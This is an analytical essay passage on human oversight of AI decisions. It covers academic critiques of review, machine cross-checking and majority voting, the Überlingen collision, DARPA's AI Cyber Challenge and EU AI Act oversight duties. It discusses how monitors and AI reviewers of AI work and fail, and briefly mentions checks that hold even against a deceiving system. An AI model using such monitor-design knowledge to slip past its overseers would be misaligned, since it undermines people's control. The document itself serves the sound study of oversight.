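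Jake Goldenfein is more pessimistic in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026). He lists three aims people give for oversight: better performance, human agency and a way to assign responsibility. He finds it difficult to show that oversight achieves any of them, and says that empirical studies consistently find no gain in performance. But he also criticises those studies for drawing general lessons from highly stylised experiments, and the whole field for treating oversight as one thing. The law sometimes has the overseer make the final decision and sometimes has them operate the system, so a finding about caseworkers who sign refusals needn't hold for an engineer who monitors the software. People who judge oversight by its results therefore shouldn't reject all of it because of a few experiments.

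This view also has a gap, because somebody must decide which results are good. Suppose the office can set its system to make either 100 wrong refusals and 600 wrong payments, or 300 wrong refusals and 200 wrong payments. The second setting makes 500 errors instead of 700, but a person who thinks that leaving someone without food is far worse than overpaying someone else will still choose the first, and counting errors cannot prove her wrong. People with authority must settle such questions, so the results view requires a human in command as much as the guidelines do, though it doesn't require a person in the loop.

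### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green thinks that mandatory review can do harm beyond the errors it misses. He read 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion, or demand "meaningful" human input, though none of the documents defines the word. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. When officials worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, requiring a human reviewer eases their concern without fixing the algorithm.

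Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk, when they sentence people, provided that the judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the Court's concerns about error and bias still apply. The Austrian employment service similarly praises its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but answers criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion".

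Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. In the benefits office, adding the missing scholarship exemption to the rules is plainly better than hiring people who might notice the scholarship in each family's file. He adds that even perfect reviewers would be no help against a tool that is unjust in itself, such as one for mass surveillance, and that they would make the tool harder to object to.

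*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, and observes that the phrase rarely refers to the people whose cases the system decides. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, also warns of an illusion of control but still considers human oversight a necessary safeguard.

Green would also keep people involved. He wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to show by experiment that any planned human oversight will work. Developers would test the arrangement on ordinary people in a laboratory, then on the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the proposal, and the agency would keep monitoring the arrangement once it was in use. His model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for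 surveillance technology since 2018.

How much the algorithm may do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Suppose the benefits office runs the experiment on 1,000 old claims with known answers. The system alone gets 50 wrong, caseworkers alone get 80 wrong, and caseworkers who see the system's answer get 60 wrong. Simple claims, which need little discretion, should go mainly to the system, because adding a reviewer makes the results worse. Hardship payments need a lot of discretion, so people should decide them. They may use the system's advice if the same test on hardship claims shows that it reduces their errors, as it did in the first test. If the system were untrustworthy, Green would keep it out of hardship payments altogether.

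Green argues persuasively that a human signature can't make an unacceptable system acceptable. Defenders of the principle should welcome this, since they too regard empty review as a breach of it. Green's claim that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad systems is less certain. Green gives good examples, but nobody knows whether the Wisconsin court, without such a policy, would have banned COMPAS or let judges use it without warnings.

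The demand for proof also has limits. Laux supports it where there is a workable benchmark, such as avoiding deaths and injuries. For fairness or fundamental rights, people must first agree on what a good outcome is, and a written justification may create "illusions of normative certainty". A defender of the principle can go further and argue that a claimant's right to a human judgement doesn't depend on experiments at all. Courts wouldn't abolish the right to a hearing if they learned that hearings seldom change the outcome. This is a good argument for someone who wants a hearing, but it doesn't help an office that appoints a reviewer to catch errors and never checks whether she catches any.

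The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His alternative gives less work to the caseworker and more to the director, the council and the voters.

### Promising in advance to defer

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Johannes Himmelreich (2026) makes a stronger case against relying on the caseworker. He argues that people who use AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they are least likely to follow the advice in the cases where it would help most.

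Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims from people with several small jobs. Each payslip is simple, so the claims look easy, but the rules for combining the incomes are tricky. The system would get 100 of these claims wrong, and a caseworker deciding alone would get 300 wrong. Because she feels sure of herself, she overrules the system whenever it disagrees with her, and the office ends up with her 300 errors. If she had promised in advance to accept the system's answer on such claims, the office would have had only 100.

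Himmelreich argues that decision-makers who recognise their own limits should commit in advance to defer to AI, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If they don't, he holds, third parties may make the commitment for them.

The comparison also fits the principled view. Odysseus himself ordered the crew to tie him up, and they untied him once the ship was past the Sirens. He was a human in command who took himself out of the loop for a limited time and a stated purpose. He also relied on Circe's warning rather than his own sense of danger. The office likewise needs evidence that the system does better on these claims, gathered without relying on the caseworker's impressions.

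That evidence can go out of date. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) offers a reason for keeping people in control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. People may notice signs that the AI is wrong or working outside its domain, so anyone who defers to it should set checkpoints for reconsidering. But if the caseworker breaks her promise whenever a file feels wrong, she will break it on just the files she misjudges. It would be safer for the director to set the conditions in advance. Caseworkers could go back to deciding for themselves if the law changes or if errors in the monthly sample pass 7%. They could also step in whenever a claimant supplies a fact the system lacks, such as that the payslips belong to someone else with the same name. Himmelreich's argument applies to trusting one's own feel for a case, not to using new information.

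His claim about third parties holds for only some people. The director may bind the caseworker, who decides claims on the office's behalf and has no personal right to decide them her way. But an AI system's accuracy doesn't give a hospital authority over a patient's body. Committing a patient to the treatment the system chose, on the grounds that patients are poor judges of their own cases, would be what Laitinen and Sahlgren call paternalism.

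The abstract of Himmelreich's talk gives no figures for how often people misjudge difficulty or how much better the system is, and the number of decisions the argument covers depends on both. The argument supports committing to follow the system on kinds of claims that the office has tested, but not on all claims.

### Distrusting the overseers too

Laux accepts much of the evidence against overseers, though he notes that researchers still disagree about their biases. He proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through limited terms of office and independent courts. Courts apply the same idea to juries, using twelve jurors partly because one might be corrupt.

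Overseers can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux also separates people who can influence a decision before the system's output is final, such as caseworkers, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal panels. This distinction helps identify where oversight fails. A caseworker may know benefit law well but have a target of 60 files an hour, while an auditor may have enough time but hope that the software company will hire her again.

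Laux proposes six principles, and the benefits office could apply them all. It would publish evidence that its reviewers can do the job. It would rotate its auditors so that none depends on repeat business. Several people would make each important decision together, and no single body would check everything. Claimants could appeal or go to court. The office would disclose how its reviewers work, how well they perform and whether they use AI.

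Laux acknowledges that these measures can conflict. Rotating auditors protects them from capture but leaves them with less experience. Panels can balance out individual biases, but their members can also reinforce each other's mistakes. Two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, so he would add a third. Having three people review each of the 10,000 claims would require thirty caseworkers. Having three review each of 200 appeals would take 6,000 minutes, or six-tenths of one caseworker's month. Institutional distrust is therefore practical mainly for appeals and audits.

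Supporters of the guidelines have little reason to resist any of this. Laux writes that the essence of human oversight lies in "maintaining human control of technology", and that he isn't offering arguments for ending it. But he also sees that his principles could turn into a performance contest between people and machines. If the office publishes its reviewers' results every year and they always do worse than the system, distrust gives it no reason to keep them. Laux's commitment to human control then has to rest on something else, such as the public's right to govern its institutions, which protects the director's authority much better than the caseworker's job.

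Distrusting people is compatible with letting AI systems do some of the checking. Laux thinks people may need AI's help to audit complex systems, and he would have institutions disclose the methods and data behind that help.

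## The case for systems that check each other

Laux designs institutions on the assumption that any one overseer may fail. Engineers have long assumed the same about machines, and they usually respond by adding more machines. Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, apart from using reliable parts, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. People who want AI systems to check each other would extend this practice from calculations to decisions, such as whether to refuse a claim.

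### Comparing three sources

Suppose the benefits office can get a claimant's monthly income from her own form, her employer's payroll report and the tax authority's record. An automatic check could run like this:

1. Each source reports its figure separately. The form gives €1,400, the payroll report €1,412 and the tax record €2,400.
2. A comparator, a simple program that subtracts the figures from one another, applies a tolerance. If the office accepts differences of up to €50, the form and the payroll report agree, and the tax record agrees with neither.
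3. The program picks one value to use, for example the median, which is €1,412.
4. It shuts out the outlier. The tax record plays no further part in this claim, and the office learns that something may be wrong with it.
5. If no two sources agree, the program picks no value and falls back to a safe state that people chose beforehand.

The median is a better choice than the average, which would be €1,737, far from all three figures. If one of the three figures is wrong, the median still falls within the range of the two right ones, however far off the wrong one is.

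With a tolerance of €5, the comparator would treat the form and the payroll report as conflicting, and harmless differences would hold up many payments. With a tolerance of €1,100, it would accept the wrong tax record. Even €50 fails when the income limit lies between two figures that agree within the tolerance. If the limit is €1,405, the form leads to a grant and the payroll report to a refusal, but the comparator finds no conflict. The program should therefore also compare the decisions that the figures lead to.

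A train has an obvious safe state because it can stop, but a benefits office has no harmless default. Holding a payment hurts a claimant who qualifies, and making it may cost the public money. The office could pay last month's amount until someone settles the conflict. That rule treats one kind of mistake as worse than another, so people have to choose it before the program runs.

### Two out of three

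A decision to grant or refuse has no median, so the systems vote instead. Suppose three systems each fail independently with probability p = 0.01, and the office follows the majority. The vote goes wrong if all three fail, which has probability p³, or if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) because there are three possible pairs. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0003, so the vote fails about once in 3,400 cases, compared with once in 100 for a single system.

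This calculation multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the systems fail independently. If one failure in ten affects all three systems at once, those failures alone have a probability of 0.001, more than three times the result of the formula. AI systems trained on similar data may well fail together.

If the systems fail independently, the same formula cuts the benefits office's error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, or from 500 wrong decisions a month to 73. Two systems would both be wrong on 25 of the 10,000 claims and disagree on 950, with no way to tell which is right. A third system could settle those 950, but it would get 5% of them wrong, about 48, in addition to the 25 that the first two both got wrong. A caseworker could settle the 950 instead, which would take her most of a month at ten minutes each. Five systems voting would leave about 12 errors, again if they fail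 independently.

### Why it takes four to cope with one

Two-out-of-three voting needs a reliable comparator and voters that all work from the same input. Lamport and colleagues studied what happens without these. A broken sensor may send different values to different processors. Even a working clock can give two processors different values if one reads it just before it advances and the other just after. Wiring every processor to the same sensor doesn't solve the problem, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1.

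"The Byzantine Generals Problem" tells a story about generals of the Byzantine army who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. Some of these officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors, who may report anything to anyone. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

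Three officers can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to act the same way in both. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack, so he must also attack if the commander sent two different orders. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

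Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The commander sends his order to all three, each tells the others what he received, and each follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on his orders accurately, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice. If there is no majority, they all retreat.

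In larger groups, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 officers, so one traitor requires four officers, two require seven and three require ten. Suppose a method worked with only 3f officers. Three officers could then use it if each played the parts of f officers. One traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the method can handle, so three officers could cope with one traitor. That is impossible, so no such method exists.

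For the benefits office, the commander might be an employer's payroll software that reports €1,400 to the office and €2,400 to the tax authority. If the office asks the tax authority what figure it received, the tax authority's system will answer €2,400. The office can't tell whether that system or the payroll software is at fault. If a pension fund also receives the payroll report, the three recipients can exchange figures, and those that work properly will settle on the same one.

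Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, so offices that exchange signed records can use fewer systems. If the payroll software signs each report, two signed reports with different figures for the same month prove that it is at fault, and three systems are enough.

The result guarantees that the sound systems agree, but not that they are right. If the payroll software sends them all the same wrong income, they will all use it. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend separate sources for any important input, as with the form, the payroll report and the tax record. They also want to stop a few traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they don't try to define one. The office's treatment of scholarships would be a bad plan, and voters that all follow the same rules will agree on it.

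### What each check compares

An AI system's output is usually more complicated than an income figure, so the choice of what to compare it with matters more. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses AI models that write, defend and test software, and distinguishes checking against the checking model's own expectation, against a written specification, and against the requirement the system exists to meet.

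The simplest check is to compare a system's input data or its answer with records that someone else keeps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who checks a language model's schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, checking one at random exposes the fault with a probability of at least 1/J, or 5% with 20 requirements. The organiser samples because her time is short, but a program can check all 20 and is certain to find any conflict with the records. This check is only as reliable as the records, and a record copied from the payroll report can't correct errors in that report.

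Some answers are much quicker to check than to produce. Zhang and colleagues mention a test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds for the product of two large tables of numbers. The checker multiplies both the original tables and the claimed answer by a random string of zeros and ones and compares the results, which is faster than repeating the whole multiplication. A wrong answer fails at least half the time, so twenty tries with fresh strings miss it less than once in a million. This bound holds however the answer was produced, even if the system that produced it was trying to deceive, so this kind of check doesn't require anyone to trust that system or understand how it works.

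A second AI model can also review the first, either by deciding the case afresh or by looking for mistakes in the first model's answer. Either way, unless someone supplies an outside reference, the second model judges the answer by what it has learned to expect. Zietsman (2026), an independent software researcher, argues that a model reviewing code without a specification checks the code against itself and not against what users want. In one of his small experiments, a model reviewed a function that estimated interest rates between two dates in a way that breaks a bond-market convention but was otherwise sound. The model approved the function in all five reviews, while raising an irrelevant concern.

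In Zietsman's first attempt at this experiment, the comments in the code stated the conventions, so the model only had to compare the code with the comments. He had accidentally given it a specification and had to rewrite the comments. The experiments are too small to measure how good AI reviewers are, and they used errors planted to test his argument instead of errors from ordinary work. But they illustrate why the same reviewer can be useful or useless depending on what else it is given to read.

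Other checks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same verdict. One such check is a test, which runs the system on a case whose right answer people have already settled. Zietsman favours tests that anyone can read, in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this must follow". The benefits office could write one for scholarships: given a household whose income exceeds the limit only because of a child's scholarship, when the household applies, then the system must grant the claim. The office can run the test before it installs the system and after every change. The faulty rules would fail it immediately, provided that the test followed the statute.

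A rule checks each real decision against a condition, such as that a payment may not exceed the legal maximum, or that a refusal on grounds of income must state an income above the limit. The second rule would catch a system that refuses someone with €1,400 when the limit is €2,000, but not one that misreads her payslip as €2,400 and refuses her on that figure.

A formal proof goes further than tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of. It shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and another program, called a proof assistant, checks each step. The office could use one for the part of its software that adds up incomes and applies the limit. A proof is much harder to get for the part that reads a doctor's letter, because nobody can write down exactly which letters describe a permanent disability. Zhang and colleagues note that when someone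 turns an informal claim into a formal theorem, the two may not match. A flawless proof that the software follows the office's manual would then cover the wrong treatment of scholarships too.

Ghanem argues that tests, rules and proofs can provide independence that a second AI model may lack, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. An AI reviewer can comment on almost anything, including a misread letter, but usually can't guarantee much. This is a good reason to use tests, rules and proofs wherever someone can state exactly what is right.

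### Every file, at machine speed

Advocates' first argument is scale. Barry (2025), in *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, quotes the Gartner analyst Alicia Mullery: "AI can make mistakes faster than we humans can catch them." The legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) write in *Better together?*, an article on the EU's AI Act, that either people or other technologies can carry out oversight. They prefer technology where the amount of information and the accuracy required far exceed human capability, as in monitoring whether electricity distribution complies with energy standards.

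A machine can look at every item. When the caseworker opens 500 random files, she finds about 25 of the 500 errors at best. A checker that reads all 10,000 files and recognises only half of the errors finds 250. Its weakness is false alarms. If it also queries 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, somebody has to clear another 190 files. Reviewing all 440 queried files would take a caseworker about 73 hours, less than half a month's work, while a proper review of everything takes ten caseworkers.

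Machines can also check decisions before they take effect, even when the decisions come very quickly. A rule that takes a thousandth of a second to apply can check an agent's 200,000 actions a month in 200 seconds of computing, so the office can hold each action, such as an email to a claimant's employer, until it passes. A second AI model takes longer than a rule, but the office can run many copies at once.

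Machines also don't get tired. A caseworker who has approved 400 correct decisions in a row may skim the next one, while a rule applies the same way to the ten-thousandth file as to the first. This consistency makes a faulty rule dangerous, because it goes wrong on every file it covers. But the office can usually correct the rule once and rerun it on all the old decisions, whereas it can't easily find out which files a tired caseworker skimmed.

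Shriram Natarajan of the consultancy ISG, whom Barry interviewed, wants companies whose AI systems check each other to record what was checked, by which model and under which criteria. For the income check, the record could hold the three figures, the tolerance and the verdict, so that an auditor could repeat the check years later. A caseworker's signature shows that she approved the file but usually not what she looked at.

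The office can also measure how good a checker is. It might plant 1,000 known errors in old files and run the checker on them every night, and again whenever the supplier changes the software. Testing a caseworker on 1,000 files would take her a month, and she might guess which files were tests.

These advantages are strongest for deterministic checks. Natarajan sees a key risk in using AI, especially generative AI, to check AI, because its output can vary from one run to the next. Testing such a checker gives the office an error rate, but the checker may still approve something it queried the day before. Marla Hay of the software company Salesforce also told Barry that each added layer makes a chain of decisions harder to trace. Even a complete log of ten models commenting on each other's comments may explain very little about how they reached a decision.

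Corrêa and colleagues still think people are often needed to oversee work such as medical diagnosis, where automated supervision alone may not serve every purpose of oversight. They also call human involvement a normative and political choice that societies might keep making even if machines could do all the checking. Their argument from scale therefore supports machine checks of incomes and payment limits better than machine rulings on hardship.

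### The collision over Überlingen

Advocates can point to a mid-air collision as an example of what can happen when a person's instruction overrides an automatic check. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

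Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Units on nearby aircraft exchange radio signals, measure the distance and height between them, and work out how long it will be until the aircraft are closest. At high altitude, a unit warns the crew when less than 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it tells them to climb or descend. The two units coordinate between themselves so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots have to carry out the instructions.

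That night the two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, the Tupolev's TCAS unit issued "climb" and the Boeing's issued "descend". The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed their TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the two units issued their instructions.

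The Zurich controller was working alone, as was normal at night, and an unexpected arrival at another airport meant he had to walk between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and the telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning on his own display and tried to call him three times, but couldn't get through. After repeating his order, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew about traffic on their right, though the Boeing was coming from the left. He was back at the other screen when the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending. Meanwhile, the two TCAS units were working directly from each other's signals and didn't depend on his attention or his telephone.

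The advocates' reading is fair but incomplete. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The German investigators listed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to continue against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, their report describes TCAS as "a semi-automatic system which shall serve as a last line of defence". Once TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, its design allows the crew only to follow it.

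The Tupolev's crew were following their training, not acting recklessly. Their flight manual ranked the controller's instructions above those of TCAS, and the manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could easily take to mean the same thing. The Boeing's crew also followed their training, but their manual put TCAS first. The investigators counted the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the accident's deeper causes. An automatic check can't reliably protect anyone unless the people who receive its result agree on whether it outranks a human instruction.

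The TCAS units didn't recover from the disagreement either. TCAS is designed to reverse an instruction that isn't working. But with both aircraft descending, the units told the Boeing to descend faster and, 14 seconds later, the Tupolev to climb faster. These instructions still depended on both crews obeying.

Überlingen is also a single accident, chosen because the machine's instruction was good, so it can't show how often such systems are right. The goal of TCAS is also unusually easy to specify. Nobody disputes that two aircraft shouldn't collide, and the units can measure whether they are about to. With only 35 seconds left, a person also hardly has time to reconsider. A benefits office normally has days, but it still needs to decide in advance whether a caseworker can release a payment that the income check has blocked, so that two caseworkers don't follow opposite rules.

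### The AI Cyber Challenge

A larger test came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition to build systems that find security flaws in software and repair them without human help. Seven of the original 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the teams had no access to their systems for about 143 hours, so the systems had to manage their own computing and budgets. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

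The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, most of them written by hand so that the models wouldn't remember them from their training data. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them, or 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43, or 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

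This is strong evidence that automated checks can work unattended, mainly because of how the competition decided whether a system was right. To claim a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave; another model's opinion that the code looked dangerous wasn't enough. A repair had to stop the misbehaviour while keeping the program working, and the organisers tested it against the inputs that every team had found, including those its author had never seen. Inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score on a challenge, only slightly if 90% of its submissions were accurate but by 13% if only 40% were.

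All seven systems combined language models with older tools, including fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something fails. The language models helped by writing promising inputs, picking out suspicious code and drafting repairs. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran several independent methods of finding flaws in parallel and used eight different repair agents. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Both designs relied on a range of methods, like the office that compares a form, a payroll report and a tax record.

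The 54 flaws are the combined total of seven systems, so a company that installed one of them should expect fewer. Nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained, so the 18 discoveries can't be turned into a success rate. People also chose the programs, supplied the entry points through which the systems could test them, and held three practice rounds that let teams fix faults in their systems before the final. After the final, people reported the real flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software.

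The benefits office could copy the competition's method for part of its work by requiring any system that questions a decision to name the record that contradicts it. But a refusal that follows the office's rules and still breaks the law doesn't cause a program to crash. To catch such refusals, the office would need a set of claims with answers that lawyers had worked out from the statute, and it would have to update the set whenever parliament changed the law.

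## What the law requires

Two European laws limit what a benefits office in the EU may leave to machines, so the office can't choose a check only by how many errors it catches. The AI Act regulates the system itself, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, regulates decisions that use people's data. The AI Act doesn't require a caseworker to read all 10,000 files, but the GDPR can come close to requiring it unless a law authorises the office to decide by machine.

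### Which systems, and from when

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The office's system is plainly one of these.

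Hiring caseworkers doesn't take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list. In draft guidance published in May 2026, the Commission said that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The guidance isn't binding, and the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

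The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

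Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An office that installs its system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore decide about 320,000 claims between the starting date and that deadline without having to comply. If it waits until January 2028 to install the system, it has to comply immediately. A bank that scores borrowers with an old system might never have to comply, as long as it doesn't significantly change the system's design.

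### What Article 14 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. In law, a natural person is a human being, not a company or public body, so neither a second AI system nor an institution can be the overseer.

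Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the benefits office, a caseworker would have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong, such as a sudden rise in refusals;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing what a confidence score of 80% means;
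- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

These are abilities, which a caseworker can have without using. If she can reverse any refusal but confirms all 10,000 decisions without reading them, the system may still satisfy the fourth item. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 suggests otherwise, but the article doesn't explain how to measure effectiveness. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the Act for not limiting how long a person may spend overseeing a system. A caseworker could oversee a system for eight hours and the system could still comply.

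### Safety in the article, autonomy in the preamble

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise "risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The paragraph doesn't mention autonomy, although the 2019 guidelines had based oversight on it. Legislators instead put autonomy in recital 27, which summarises the guidelines as calling for AI that "respects human dignity and personal autonomy". Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but don't create duties by themselves.

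Suppose the office proves by experiment that results get worse when caseworkers review every refusal, as in the invented case where wrong refusals rose from 250 to 300. If the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, the office would have a good argument for lighter supervision in a dispute. It still couldn't remove the overseers, because Article 14(1) requires human overseers whatever the experiment finds. Article 14 therefore has the purpose favoured by people who judge oversight by its results, but it also requires humans, as the guidelines do.

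A lawyer could argue that the words "fundamental rights" require overseers to protect autonomy too. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, and legislators wrote in a recital that such systems threaten "fundamental rights, including victims' human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life". But the recital refers to the autonomy of the people whom the system affects, so the argument would help the claimant much more than a caseworker who wants to keep her discretion.

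### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has one stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters. Suppose each of the two people would accept 20 of every 100 false matches. If they judge independently, both will accept about four of the 100, but if the second person copies the first, both will accept the same 20.

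The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the exemption removes the second person's check from some of the cases where it matters most. Article 26 still bars police who search recorded footage this way from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

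### Whether the office must use the oversight it has

Article 14 binds providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems. The benefits office is a deployer, an organisation that uses such a system, and its duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must "assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority".

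Wojdyło's article in *In Principle* examines a literal reading on which this provision determines only who oversees the system if anybody does. Similarly, a rule that employers must assign driving to licensed drivers doesn't oblige a company to own a van. Two other provisions lend this reading some support. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to implement oversight. The two-person rule for biometric matches requires human verification, which suggests that legislators said so explicitly when they wanted humans to check a system.

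Wojdyło rejects the literal reading, though he considers the drafting a serious defect. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The recitals also describe oversight as necessary for reducing risk.

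His conclusion is persuasive, because oversight that nobody exercises can't prevent or minimise anything. But a duty that depends on the provider's instructions is only as strict as they are. If the manual tells the office to "sample decisions as needed", an office that samples ten a month can claim to have followed it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties apply however one reads the rule on assigning overseers, so the director can't avoid all responsibility by leaving that job vacant.

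### How closely someone has to watch

Wojdyło thinks the Act requires a human in the loop only in special cases, such as biometric identification and assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. In other cases, he argues, how closely humans must oversee a system depends on whether anyone can undo its decisions, because overseers must be able either to override or reverse an output or to decide beforehand not to use the system.

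Wojdyło's example is software that watches several thousand students sitting an exam and expels those it judges to be cheating. A student expelled by mistake loses her chance to take the exam, so someone must review each expulsion before it takes effect and have enough time to judge it. If a decision can be reversed, Wojdyło thinks it may be enough to review the ones that people challenge, though he recommends periodically testing others as well.

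The office can reverse a refused benefit and pay the arrears later, but that doesn't get a claimant her flat back if her landlord has evicted her in the meantime. If the law treats refusals as irreversible, someone must examine all 3,000 of them before the letters go out, and the office needs three caseworkers. Otherwise, the office could review 200 appeals and a random sample of 500 decisions, which would take one caseworker seven-tenths of a month at ten minutes a file. Wojdyło doesn't discuss benefits, and he presents his conclusions as one possible interpretation. A sensible compromise might be to check refusals in advance when the claimant has no other income, and to review the rest on appeal.

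### Whether a machine can do the overseeing

Wojdyło argues from the words "natural persons" that machines may help an overseer but not replace her. Even with their help, she must herself be aware of what the system is doing, because no tool can be aware of it for her. He accepts that some systems will have to run more slowly as a result.

In a June 2026 discussion on the Commission's online forum, a user named Remy Wehrung argued for giving machines a larger role in oversight. Phiri (2026) had started the discussion in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* by asking whether an organisation could show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, what the doctor had seen and whether intervention had really been possible. Wehrung replied that few organisations will have employees continuously supervise every AI-assisted decision. He expected organisations to use automated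 supervisors that record the context of each decision and check that human oversight remains available and effective. He suggested that complying with Article 14 may not require a person to perform every oversight activity.

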